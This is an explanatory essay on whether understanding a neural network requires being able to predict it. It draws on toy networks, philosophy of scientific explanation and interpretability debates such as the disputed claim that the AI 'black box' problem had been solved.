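# Does understanding a neural network require being able to predict it?

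## What there is to understand about a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical formula that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. The formula contains adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Engineers choose the shape of the formula, but a training procedure sets the parameters by making many small corrections until the outputs fit a large body of examples. Llama 3.1-8B, a fairly small language model from Meta, has about eight billion parameters. No engineer picked any of them for a reason, which is much of why people who build networks can disagree about whether anyone understands them.

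### A network with two parameters

The whole procedure fits in a network that takes a single number *x* and has two parameters, *a* and *b*:

*f*(*x*) = *b* × max(0, *a* × *x*)

The inner part multiplies the input by *a* and replaces any negative result with zero. The outer part multiplies the result by *b*. Many large networks use long chains of similar steps.

Suppose the training data contain two examples. The correct output is 2 for the input 1, and 4 for the input 2. Both parameters start at 1, so the network outputs 1 and 2, which are off by 1 and 2. The loss measures how wrong the outputs are. If we define it here as the average of the squared errors, it is (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5.

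Gradient descent, the standard training method, reduces the loss in steps. At each step, a program calculates how fast the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, then shifts all the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. At the start, the loss falls at a rate of 5 per unit increase in either parameter. With a step size of 0.05, both parameters rise by 0.25, to 1.25, and the loss drops to about 0.48. A second step brings them to about 1.39 and the loss to about 0.015. They settle near 1.41, the square root of two, where their product is 2 and the network doubles any positive input.

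The trained network outputs 6 for the input 3, which was not in the training data. Performing well on such inputs is called generalisation. The input −3 is out-of-distribution, meaning that the training data contained no inputs of its kind. The network outputs 0 for it because the inner part cuts off everything negative. If the examples came from a rule of doubling, the right answer was −6, but the two training examples could not have corrected this error.

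The starting values matter too. If *a* starts at 2 and *b* at 0.5, training ends with *a* at roughly 2.1 and *b* at roughly 0.95, which are different parameters that produce the same doubling. If *a* starts at −1, the inner part is zero for both training inputs, so no small change to either parameter affects the loss. Gradient descent then never changes the parameters, and the loss stays at 10.

### Code, training and the trained network

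"Understanding a neural network" can mean understanding its code, its training process, or the particular network that training produces. The code includes the architecture, which is the layout of the formula. Training changes the parameters from their starting values to their final ones. In the two-parameter case, a reader who understands the formula can work out the rest with a pencil. With eight billion parameters, understanding one of the three is not enough to understand the others. An engineer can write the code without being able to explain why the trained network generalises, and the same code run on different data produces a different network.

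IBM's *What is black box AI?*, an explainer for business readers, says that developers broadly know how data moves through each layer of a network but might not know what it means when a certain combination of its units becomes active. Publishing the code does not help explain what the combination means.

*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) sets a much more demanding standard by comparing AI models with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that advanced AI threatens human survival and so are parties to the dispute, write that Deep Blue's engineers could have stated exactly what every number in the program meant and predicted with some confidence how changing one would change the play. They judge that research on the insides of AI models has reached less than a thousandth of that level, though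 they admit they did not calculate the figure. But a physiologist can understand a heart without assigning a role to each molecule in it, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves credit biologists with knowing far more about organs than anyone knows about AI models. Still, the comparison identifies a real feature of the third object, since the numbers in a trained network have whatever roles gradient descent happened to give them, rather than meanings chosen by people as in Deep Blue.

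### What one might predict

Many people would test a claim to understand a network by asking for a prediction, but there are several quite different things to predict.

One thing to predict about a neural network is its output for a single input. Another is an average over many inputs. If an engineer tests an image classifier on 10,000 pictures kept out of training and it mislabels 2 per cent of them, the engineer can expect about 2 per cent errors on the next 10,000 pictures from the same source, without knowing which pictures those will be or how the classifier works. Averages can be easy to predict even when single cases are not, and this is also true outside AI. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, discusses the economist Thomas Schelling's simulation of segregated neighbourhoods. Two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard. Any coin with more than 70 per cent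 of its neighbours of the other kind moves to the nearest free square, and this repeats until no coin moves. The board ends up segregated. Nobody can tell beforehand where a given coin will finish, since that depends on the starting layout and the order of moves, but Sullivan argues that not knowing this doesn't reduce our understanding of why the pattern appears.

The engineer's 2 per cent figure holds only while new pictures resemble the old ones. Out-of-distribution inputs need a separate prediction, and success on familiar inputs helps little in making it. For example, we can calculate the two-parameter network's output for −3 from its formula, but not from a thousand successful tests on positive numbers.

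We can also try to predict how changing something inside a network will change its output. Anyone can see from the formula that doubling *b* doubles every output, but the effect of a change inside a language model is much harder to predict. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a 2024 demonstration by Transluce, an independent research lab, in which Llama 3.1-8B gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger. The researchers looked at which of the model's activations (the numbers a network computes while producing its output) were strongest, and found some that usually accompany dates, the 9/11 attacks and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky praised the work but said the same fix would be trivial in a five-line program.

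Finally, one might predict the result of training before running it. In the small network, someone who notices that *a* starts at −1 can predict, without running a single step, that training will fail. For a large model, the equivalent would be predicting its final loss or its abilities before training it.

Running a network does not meet any of these demands. Anyone with a copy of a network can give it an input and read the output. If the network has no randomness, the copy will always give the same output as the original, and its owner doesn't need to know how it works. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about physics. The laws of physics can in principle be used to calculate what any machine will do, but someone who wants to know how a car's differential lets two wheels turn at different speeds would reasonably be unsatisfied with an answer about quantum fields.

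Running a network also gives its outputs only for the inputs that somebody runs. There are about 10<sup>236</sup> possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, which is about large enough for one handwritten digit, so no list of outputs will cover them all. A prediction has to reach the answer without doing the computation it predicts, and it has to be able to turn out wrong. By that test, training small networks to forecast the loss of a large one counts as prediction, because the large one may not follow the trend.

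### The claim that the black box had been opened

In November 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent an open letter to President Biden, and it later submitted its *written evidence on Large Language Models* to an inquiry by a committee of the British House of Lords. As Yudkowsky and Soares document, the firm told both governments that advocates of AI safety rules often allude to the "black box" nature of AI models, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". On 6 December 2023 Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, repeated the claim to a forum of the US Senate. He wrote in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem".

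The sentence supported the firm's case against regulation. Casado was defending open-source AI on the ground that open software is safer, because thousands or even millions of people can search each line for flaws. That is a reasonable argument about code that people wrote. It applies to a trained network only if people who inspect the parameters can tell what the parameters do, and the "black box" complaint is that they can't. Without the claim that this problem had been solved, the argument would have covered the first object of understanding, the code, but not the third.

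The firm did not specify the advances. In *EIS XIII* (2024), Stephen Casper, a researcher who has criticised the field's publicity, suggested that enthusiasm about interpretability research had led to the claim. A commenter objected that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, whose work Casper was discussing, had never presented the problem as solved.

Specialists rejected the claim. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team that studies the internal mechanisms of models, said almost any machine-learning researcher should have known it was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". *Lies and deception* (2024), an attack on the firm's lobbying against a Californian AI bill, also quotes Nanda calling the claim "massively against the scientific consensus".

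The signatories of the letter to Biden included the economist Tyler Cowen, the programmer John Carmack and Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta. Carmack later said he "hadn't proofread" the letter. He called the statement "clearly incorrect", but added, "I don't care much about that issue". When pressed, Casado also acknowledged that the claim was untrue. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government. The accounts of both admissions come from the firm's opponents, but the claim itself appears in Casado's written testimony, and no specialist is on record defending it.

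People disagree about how well neural networks are understood. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an essay on interpretability that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* agrees that this is true of the inner workings of connected neurons, but objects to applying it to everything a chatbot does. It argues that a model that produces an alarming passage is responding to text by generating similar text, and that "we know how that part works". SignalFire's *If we don’t understand AI, how can we build it?*, an investor's blog post, lists LeCun among the critics of language models who hold that people fundamentally do understand them, because the models approximately repeat their training data. These claims concern training and its overall effect, so someone could accept them all and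 still have no idea what any particular parameter does.

Nanda's own position has moderated in a different direction. He compared the work to inventing "the biology of neural networks" when speaking to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation with a podcast. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as saying that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out", though he thought the field had achieved useful things without it. So a person can be certain that the black box problem is unsolved and still doubt that solving it completely is a sensible goal.

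### Understanding a network and understanding with one

Scientists also use networks to study other things. Deep Patient, one of Sullivan's cases, is a network that uses large numbers of medical records to predict illnesses, including schizophrenia and severe diabetes, more accurately than competing models. How the network arrives at its predictions is a separate question from what scientists can learn about schizophrenia from those predictions.

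Sullivan argues that we can answer the second question before we answer the first. A climate scientist whose model calculates factorials (products such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) does not need to know which of several methods the computer uses, as long as the results are right. In Sullivan's view, the limit on what we can learn from a model is "link uncertainty", a shortage of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent. Schelling's checkerboard explained little about real cities until surveys gave some evidence that real people's preferences work in a similar way.

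One objection to the comparison with factorials is that a factorial has a definition independent of any program, so a programmer can check the program against it. Nobody has such a definition of the function from medical records to future illness, and the function that the trained network actually computes has no short description. If it is also unclear why the network succeeds on new patients, doctors may learn that certain records go with certain diseases without learning why. This is a less serious problem if understanding only has to provide a promising lead for further research than if it has to provide an explanation.

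Whoever is right about that, a network could teach medicine a great deal while remaining obscure. Nanda and Andreessen Horowitz disagreed about the network itself, as do people who hold the four main views of what understanding one requires. On one view, people understand a network only if their account of it lets them predict what it will do or what training will produce. On another, knowing how engineers build and train networks is enough, and the billions of parameters are a detail. A third view is that understanding comes from reformulation, which means rewriting the network as a simpler and more familiar kind of model that behaves in the same or nearly the same way. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability hold that one has to find the internal features and circuits that produce the network's behaviour.

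## The view that understanding must show itself in prediction

Suppose a chatbot gets a sum wrong and somebody explains that it picked up bad habits from its training data. If it had got the sum right, the same person could have explained that it picked up good habits. Either explanation might be true, but neither gives a reason to expect a wrong answer rather than a right one. People who hold the predictive standard think a lot of talk about neural networks is no better than this. They would ask the person to say beforehand which sums the chatbot will get wrong, and to accept that a failed prediction counts against the explanation.

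### Theories that nothing could count against

The philosopher Karl Popper had a similar complaint about Freudian psychoanalysis and Marx's theory of history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), Popper thought these theories could explain anything, because their supporters could always adjust the explanation afterwards, so no event ever counted against them. Einstein's general theory of relativity, by contrast, made a prediction that a measurement could have contradicted. It implied that starlight passing the sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, about a two-thousandth of a degree, and in 1919 astronomers travelled to Brazil and the Gulf of Guinea to measure the bending during an eclipse.

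In his 2007 essay *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)*, Yudkowsky advises judging beliefs by what they lead us to expect. If you know the height of a 120-metre building and the strength of gravity, you expect to hear a bowling ball dropped from the top crash about five seconds later. By contrast, a student might learn that a novelist is "retropositional" and that retropositional novelists show "alienated resublimation", and pass a quiz on this, but have no idea what to expect in the novels. Yudkowsky calls such beliefs "floating" and tests them by asking what they rule out. The same test works on claims about AI. If someone says a network "has a rich representation of chess", we can ask which moves we should then be surprised to see it make.

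Yudkowsky's historical example is phlogiston, a substance that people once thought caused fire. He writes that the belief gave no advance predictions, which is a little unfair. If burning things release a substance, they should get lighter, but experimenters found that some got heavier. Defenders of the theory then proposed that phlogiston had negative weight, which made the theory compatible with both weight loss and weight gain. So a theory can make testable predictions at first and lose them as people patch it, which is a reason to ask for a new prediction after each patch.

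### Explanation as late prediction

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, gave the standard its most exact form. One of their examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly and then rises quickly. The glass warms first and expands, making more room inside, so the mercury's surface falls. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does.

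This explanation combines particular facts (a glass tube partly full of mercury, a bath of hot water) with general laws about how glass and mercury conduct heat and expand. Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for such an explanation: it must logically entail the description of the event; it must contain general laws that are required for the deduction; it must be testable by observation or experiment, at least in principle; and all its statements must be true.

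These conditions don't depend on when someone carries out the deduction. A physicist who carries it out after watching the mercury move is explaining the movement, but would have been predicting it by carrying out the same deduction beforehand. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that an explanation is fully adequate only if, had it been taken into account in time, it "could have served as a basis for predicting the phenomenon under consideration". Philosophers call this the symmetry thesis.

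The network with two parameters in the previous section satisfies this requirement. The explanation of why training fails when the parameter *a* starts at −1 consists of the network's formula, the rule for gradient descent, the starting values and the two training examples. From these, anyone can deduce before training starts that the loss will stay at 10. For a network with billions of parameters, people can also write down the formula and the rule, but no one can carry out the deduction by hand, and having a computer do it just means training the network.

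Hempel and Oppenheim knew that everyday explanations usually fail to meet their requirements. People say that a car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed, but nobody could have predicted the accident from that information alone. Hempel and Oppenheim considered such an explanation incomplete because it leaves out the laws and most of the relevant conditions. Sometimes the missing parts are easy to supply, as when we say that a lump of sugar disappeared because someone put it in hot tea. But nobody can supply them when a critic explains an artist's style by a neurosis, and Hempel and Oppenheim thought the critic had at best found a direction for further research.

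### Why fitting the facts afterwards counts for less

The symmetry thesis treats deducing an event before it happens the same as deducing it afterwards, but many scientists feel that the two differ. Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field* (2013), describe three scientists. One makes a prediction from her theory, and a test confirms it. Another collects evidence and then changes her theory to fit. The third does the same in secret, then presents the evidence she already has as a prediction. The third scientist has plainly cheated. But if fitting a theory to known facts (accommodation) supports it just as well as predicting new ones, it is hard to see what she gained by lying.

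A thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher suggests what she gained. One person watches 99 coin tosses that come out in no apparent order, writes down the results, and adds a prediction that the 100th toss will be heads. Another writes down the same hundred results before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. The same evidence fits both lists, but most of us would bet on heads only in the second case. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10<sup>29</sup>, so it is much more likely that the second person has some reliable way of knowing the results.

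Marc Lange, another philosopher, changed one detail of the example by making the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. We would then trust either person to continue the pattern. We can already see that something connects the tosses, so we don't need a successful prediction to reveal it. Luck also becomes a better explanation for a successful prediction as the number of guessers grows. If a thousand researchers each predict something different about a network and only the one who was right publishes, readers will think the prediction more impressive than it was.

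The best-developed account of what goes wrong with accommodation concerns overfitting, which means matching the accidents in a set of data along with the pattern. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it includes no protection against this. Suppose ten measurements lie near a straight line, with some random error in each. A line has two adjustable numbers and will miss most of the points slightly. A polynomial with ten adjustable numbers can pass through all of them exactly, but it will swing about between them and usually predict the next measurement badly. A formula due to the statistician Hirotugu Akaike scores each type of curve by its expected accuracy on new data:

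score = log Pr(data | best-fitting curve of that type) − *k*

The first term is the logarithm of how probable the curve makes the data, and *k* is the number of adjustable parameters. If the true relationship is a straight line and the errors follow a bell curve of known width, the polynomial's exact fit raises the first term by 4 on average. Its eight extra parameters lower the score by 8, so the line scores better on average.

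Hitchcock and Sober apply this to two invented scientists. Penny builds a theory on part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie has all the data before she proposes anything. If we can compute the scores of both theories, it doesn't matter that Penny predicted some of the data and Annie didn't. If we can't see how the theories came about, Penny's success is a reason to think she did not overfit, and we have no such reason in Annie's case.

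Some philosophers doubt that prediction has any special value. John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions were good for impressing "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other ground for it, and that this ground provides the support we credit to the timing. Colin Howson gave a case where accommodation, or fitting a hypothesis to data already seen, is obviously fine. If you draw many tickets from an urn, replacing each one, and about 30 per cent are black, you have good reason to believe that about 30 per cent of the tickets in the urn are black, even though you took the figure from the draws.

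These objections count against the idea that predicting a result before seeing it is valuable in itself. They do little to weaken the more modest idea that successful prediction is a sign of something else, such as a reliable method or the absence of overfitting. In Howson's urn example, we know how the draws work and only one number is unknown. To explain a large network's behaviour, people have to choose which parts to look at, which inputs to try and which words to use for the result, and nobody has a formula for the right penalty for all those choices. Douglas and Magnus make this point about explanatory theories generally. Without an equivalent of Akaike's score, new predictions are the main protection against overfitted theories.

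Engineers already take this precaution with networks. Douglas and Magnus mention Paul Churchland's example of a network that learns to tell rocks from mines by sonar. If it has too much internal structure, it can store the answer for each training example and then fail on new echoes. (Large modern networks often generalise better than this traditional worry suggests.) Engineers check for this failure by testing the network on echoes that were not in the training data. The predictive standard requires people who explain networks to test their explanations in the same way.

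Proponents of this view also have a psychological reason to require prediction. In *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009), Douglas cites J. D. Trout's argument that overconfidence and hindsight alone can produce a feeling of understanding. After an event, we settle on a story we would never have thought of beforehand, and the feeling is the same whether or not the story is right.

### Barometers, flagpoles and evolution

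Rain is likely when a barometer falls, but the barometer does not explain the rain, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Yet the prediction fits Hempel and Oppenheim's form for explanations, with "rain follows when barometers fall" as the law and "the barometer fell" as the particular fact. Fitting the form is therefore not enough to make something an explanation.

Hempel returned to such cases in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), where he split the symmetry thesis in two. He still held that every adequate explanation is potentially a prediction, but he left open whether every adequate prediction is potentially an explanation. He also doubted that the regularities in these cases are laws. His example was the spots that appear in the mouth before measles. A small local injection of the virus might produce the spots without the illness, so it may not be a law that measles follows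 them. Similarly, a barometer in a sealed chamber will fall if you pump out some of the air, but no rain will follow.

That is a good reply, but it depends on what would happen if someone interfered with the barometer, and we could not learn that from a list of observed barometer readings and storms.

The flagpole is a harder case. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a pole 10 metres high casts a shadow 10 metres long. Given the sun's angle, the same laws of optics and geometry let us deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height or the height from the shadow's length. But the height explains the shadow and not the reverse, since the pole is 10 metres high because somebody made it that way. Hempel noticed the same asymmetry in a pendulum. People readily explain the time of its swing by its length but not its length by the time of its swing, although a physicist can calculate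 either from the other. His four conditions do not distinguish the two directions.

Michael Scriven attacked the half of the thesis that Hempel wanted to keep, that whatever we can explain we could have predicted. He argued in 1959 that evolutionary biology explains rather than predicts. A biologist might explain that one species survived a flood because its members could swim, but could not have predicted the survival without predicting the flood. Scriven also pointed out that only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, a form of brain damage, but most people with untreated syphilis never do. A doctor can apparently explain a patient's paresis by the syphilis without having been able to predict it.

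Hempel replied that syphilis alone does not explain the paresis, just as buying a ticket does not explain winning a lottery, even though only ticket holders can win. He also distinguished the history of evolution, meaning which species appeared and disappeared, from the theory of mutation and natural selection. He thought the history describes what happened without explaining it, and that the theory explains less of it than people tend to suppose.

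This position is consistent, but it implies that doctors, historians and accident investigators explain very little. Philip Kitcher, summarising Scriven's objection, notes that we often accept a statement as an explanation without being able to turn it into a deduction of the event. Hempel could call these explanations incomplete. But if an incomplete explanation can still be a good one, people can have some understanding of an event they could not have predicted.

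Douglas has a better answer to Scriven: evolutionary theory makes many predictions. It implies that nobody will dig up human fossils alongside a *Tyrannosaurus*, and how similar the genes of different species should be. Claims about fossils already in the ground still count, because Douglas calls a claim a prediction if the person making it does not yet know the answer. She proposes that an explanation need not have been able to predict the event it explains, but must help people make further predictions that they can test. Kipling's story of how the leopard got its spots fails even this requirement, since nobody can work out from it which other animals should have spots.

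Historical scientists may not follow Douglas's recommendation. Cleland, in *Prediction and explanation in historical natural science*, argues that they often accept a hypothesis about a past event without successful predictions, and seldom reject one because a prediction failed, since the predictions tend to be vague. Perhaps they have little choice, because they cannot rerun the events they study. People who study neural networks can run the same network on a new input in seconds, and can retrain a small one with a single change, so they have much less excuse for not testing an explanation on new cases.

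### Necessary, sufficient or only evidence

People who disagree about whether understanding must show itself in prediction often have different claims in mind. One is that prediction is necessary for understanding, so someone who can't predict anything about a network doesn't understand it. Another is that prediction is sufficient, so anyone who can predict a network accurately understands it. The most modest is that successful prediction is evidence of understanding, which allows for either one without the other.

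The barometer and the flagpole are objections only to the claim that prediction is sufficient for understanding. So is Bode's Law, an old formula for the sizes of the planets' orbits, which Douglas and Magnus discuss. It successfully predicted the distance of Uranus and the location of the asteroid belt, so an astronomer who relied on it in 1840 could predict quite well, but there was no theory of why the orbits should fit the formula. In 1846, astronomers found Neptune a long way from where the formula put it.

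Scriven's examples rule out the demand that anyone who understands an event could have predicted it, but they are compatible with Douglas's demand for some new prediction or other. Similarly, with Schelling's checkerboard in the previous section, we can predict that the coins will end up segregated but not where a particular coin will go. In a dispute over the value of such simulations, Joshua Epstein argued that an explanation's ability to predict should play only a minor role in judging it. *Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict* (2009) objects that this goes against centuries of scientific practice and that simulations don't need this defence. On the more reasonable version of the claim that understanding requires prediction, a person who claims to understand why a network generalises has to predict something about generalisation, such as which change to the training data would prevent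 it, but does not have to predict the network's answer to every question.

None of these cases undermines the claim that prediction is evidence. A barometer's good predictions are still a sign that it is connected to the weather, even though they don't show how. But scientists often conflate this claim with others. In *To Explain or to Predict?*, Shmueli (2010) complains that many disciplines build statistical models to explain things and assume that a model that explains well will also predict well. If that were always true, testing the predictions separately would be unnecessary.

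### Holding networks to the standard

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, want a theory of neural networks that resembles physics. They call it "learning mechanics", and it would describe how training changes a network and what comes out at the end. They list seven things that they want from it:

- It should be fundamental, starting from a basic description of training and eventually explaining any assumptions it makes along the way.
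- It should be mathematical, with unambiguous statements about quantities.
- It should be predictive, with claims that simple, repeatable measurements support.
- It should be comprehensive, covering the training process, the network's internal representations and its final weights in a single picture.
- It should be intuitive, so that it makes deep learning less mysterious.
- It should be useful to engineers, for example by reducing the trial and error in choosing training settings.
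- It should be humble, meaning clear about where it stops working.

Simon and colleagues clearly think that prediction is necessary for the theory they want but not sufficient, since they ask separately for a theory that is fundamental and intuitive. An enormous table of correct forecasts would satisfy their third demand and fail their fifth. They also treat prediction as evidence, since they want experiments to verify every major development. They require a "predictive" theory to agree with measurements but do not say that the claim has to come before the measurement. Elsewhere they emphasise "falsifiable quantitative predictions", which is closer to what Popper wanted. Their list would be better if it required the claim to come first, because a theorist with enough free choices can often match an existing measurement.

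Simon and colleagues mostly have in mind predictions about averages and other coarse quantities, such as the loss a network reaches, and the results they cite in support are of this kind. A learning mechanics could meet all seven demands and still not explain why a chatbot invented a particular court case. They compare their project to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and they expect the two approaches to help each other.

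Nguyen (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, treats prediction and explanation as separate requirements in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*. Nguyen thinks a field needs three things to turn its findings into scientific understanding. Other people must be able to reproduce the results. Researchers must be able to anticipate what a system will do before they run the experiment, either by mathematics or by extending an observed pattern. And they must be able to explain how and why things happen, which lets them work out what would have happened in other circumstances.

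Nguyen holds that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for a mature science of AI. In deep learning, improvements from larger models and more data have become more predictable, as scaling laws illustrate, but good explanations of those improvements remain hard to find. Nguyen does not require every explanation to yield a precise forecast. The central limit theorem, for example, explains why bell curves appear so often when people collect samples, but it does not predict the next observation. Mathematical results about learning can likewise explain an outcome if they show why it was possible or likely.

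Nguyen also worries about explanations fitted after the fact. Several plausible explanations often suit the same behaviour of a network, and researchers propose many of them without validating them in advance. The modest claim that prediction is evidence is most useful here. If two explanations fit everything a network has done so far, a researcher can look for an input on which they predict different behaviour and run the network on it.

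Yudkowsky and Soares ask for something different in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, where they compare AI models with Deep Blue. They contrast Deep Blue's engineers with a biochemist who suspects that a protein has something to do with Parkinson's disease. The engineers knew everything that a number in Deep Blue meant, not just that it was related to, say, the safety of the king, because otherwise they would not have put it in.

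Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with Deep Blue implies that anyone who understood a neural network could predict the effect of an intervention, such as changing one of its numbers, as Deep Blue's engineers could. This is a version of the claim that understanding requires prediction, but it does not require predicting a model's outputs one by one. Deep Blue's engineers could not predict each of its moves, since if they had been able to work them out in their heads, they could have beaten Kasparov without the machine.

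Yudkowsky and Soares reject the claim that prediction is sufficient for understanding, since they deny that being able to calculate a machine's behaviour from the laws of physics amounts to understanding the machine. Predicting the effects of interventions would not be enough for them either, because they also want to know what the parts being changed mean. Someone who didn't know Deep Blue's code might discover by trial and error that raising a certain number made it defend its king more, and might predict that effect correctly every time without knowing what the number meant.

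## The view that knowing how networks are built and trained is enough

Deep Blue's engineers understood it because they had designed it. Engineers also design neural networks, choosing the formula, the measure of error, the training examples and the rule for adjusting the parameters. Some researchers think that anyone who knows this already understands the network, and that calling it a black box is a mistake or a sales technique.

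Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel argue for this view in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* (2026). They write that we know the structure of these networks because we designed and built them. They add that we know what the networks are for and which mathematical function we ask them to approximate, meaning which outputs we want for which inputs. For a network that labels photographs, we know how its layers fit together, that its job is labelling, and that it should give each photograph the label a person would.

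They argue against "mysterianism", a name for the idea that people cannot understand the human mind. They think it "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to say the same of a machine whose mechanism we know. One statement they criticise describes AI models as digital minds that "no one – not even their creators – can understand", and "mysterianism" is a fair name for that claim. Another says of language models only that "we do not understand how they work". The name doesn't fit this claim, because someone can make it and still expect researchers to work it out.

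Guest and colleagues also object that "understanding" is not a technical term in claims that nobody understands neural networks, and that people use the word to sell AI by making AI seem mysterious. People who make these claims do seldom say what would count as understanding. But commercial motives can also lead people to claim that neural networks are understood. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, told two governments that the industry had solved the black box problem.

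AI companies can also accept much of what Guest and colleagues say. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Anthropic researchers who wrote that they understood the trained network's mathematics exactly, since each neuron does simple arithmetic, but that "we don't understand why those mathematical operations lead to the behaviors we see". The disagreement is about whether anything important is left to understand once we know the arithmetic.

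### One unit and a thousand units

Guest and colleagues argue that nothing important is left by comparing networks with logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. In its simplest form it has two adjustable numbers, μ and *s*:

*p*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*x* − μ) / *s*))

Suppose *x* is the number of hours a student revises and *p* is the chance of passing an exam. If μ is 10 and *s* is 2, a student who revises for 10 hours has a 50 per cent chance of passing, and one who revises for 14 hours has a chance of about 88 per cent. Anyone who knows the formula can say that the chance is 50 per cent when *x* equals μ, and that a smaller *s* makes the chance change more sharply around that point.

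Many neural networks consist of units that do almost the same thing. According to Towson University's *Intro to Neural Networks*, each unit in a hidden layer (one between the input and the output) performs a logistic regression and passes the result to the next layer. Large modern networks mostly use other functions, but this doesn't affect the argument. If we understand how one unit works, Guest and colleagues ask, "what is the difference when there are many hundreds or thousands?"

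A tiny case gives one answer. Two switches, *x* and *y*, are each on (1) or off (0), and we want a unit that answers yes when exactly one of them is on. A single unit computes a weighted sum, *ux* + *vy* + *c*, and answers yes if the sum is positive. To be right in all four cases, it needs weights that satisfy these conditions:

- both switches off: *c* < 0
- only *x* on: *u* + *c* > 0
- only *y* on: *v* + *c* > 0
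- both switches on: *u* + *v* + *c* < 0

Adding the two conditions with one switch on shows that *u* + *v* + 2*c* must be positive, but adding the other two shows that it must be negative. So no weights will make a single unit work.

Three units can detect whether exactly one of two switches is on. The first detects that at least one switch is on, the second detects that both are on, and the third is active when the first is active and the second is not. With different weights, the same three units would detect something else. So someone who understands the formula for a unit still has to find out what a particular group of units does. With two switches, that takes a minute. Guest and colleagues are right that nothing mysterious happens as a network grows from one unit to three, or from three to a billion, but there is much more to find out about the larger network.

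### The double pendulum

Guest and colleagues reply that all computational systems, "from pendulums to databases", behave in ways we can't predict or control, and that experts understand them anyway. Their pendulum example is the double pendulum, in which a second pendulum hangs from the end of the first. Physicists have known its equations for centuries, but its motion can be chaotic. Harvey Mudd College's *Double Pendulum* lets visitors release two identical double pendulums from what looks like the same point, and they soon move quite differently.

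In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the starting position grows, on average, like this:

error after time *t* = starting error × exp(λ*t*)

The number λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast nearly identical motions separate. If a forecast is useful until the error reaches some tolerance, it lasts for

*T* = (1/λ) × ln(tolerance / starting error)

Because of the logarithm, measuring the starting angles a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ. Suppose λ is 7 per second, which is plausible for a tabletop pendulum, and a forecast is useless once it is off by 10 degrees. A physicist who measures the starting angles to within a hundredth of a degree can forecast about one second. An instrument a thousand times more precise would extend this to two seconds. To forecast ten seconds, the physicist would need to know the angles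 to within about 4 × 10<sup>−30</sup> degrees, which at the end of a 20-centimetre arm is a distance far smaller than a proton.

The double pendulum is a good counterexample to the view that understanding a system means being able to forecast its every move, since nobody concludes from its unpredictability that physicists don't understand it.

But physicists can predict a lot about a double pendulum without forecasting its every move. Suppose a frictionless pendulum has two equally long, almost weightless arms with equal weights at their ends, and it is released from rest with both arms 60 degrees from the vertical. Neither arm will ever swing over the top, however chaotic the motion becomes. If one unit is the energy needed to lift one weight by the length of an arm, the pendulum starts with 1.5 units more than it has when hanging straight down. The lower arm would need at least 2 units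 to go over the top, and the upper arm would need more. This prediction covers swings that nobody has measured, and it holds despite small errors in the starting angle. So physicists' understanding of the pendulum meets the milder version of the predictive standard, which requires some new predictions rather than all of them.

The comparison with neural networks also has a problem, because pendulums and networks are hard to predict for different reasons. No one can measure a pendulum's starting position precisely enough, but the owner of a network has an exact copy of every parameter and input. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a language model run on exactly the same inputs produces the same output. Chatbots' answers vary partly because their programs deliberately choose words at random. Even with this turned off, answers can vary because a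 server handles several users' requests together, and the number of requests can affect the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round the results, so a different order can give a different total. A program that adds 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracts 10<sup>20</sup> can get 0, but it gets 0.1 if it subtracts 10<sup>20</sup> from 10<sup>20</sup> before adding 0.1. Engineers can prevent this variation by fixing the order.

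Greater precision would therefore not help us understand a network. We lack a shortcut, some way to learn about the output without doing the billions of multiplications that produce it. The conservation of energy is such a shortcut for the pendulum.

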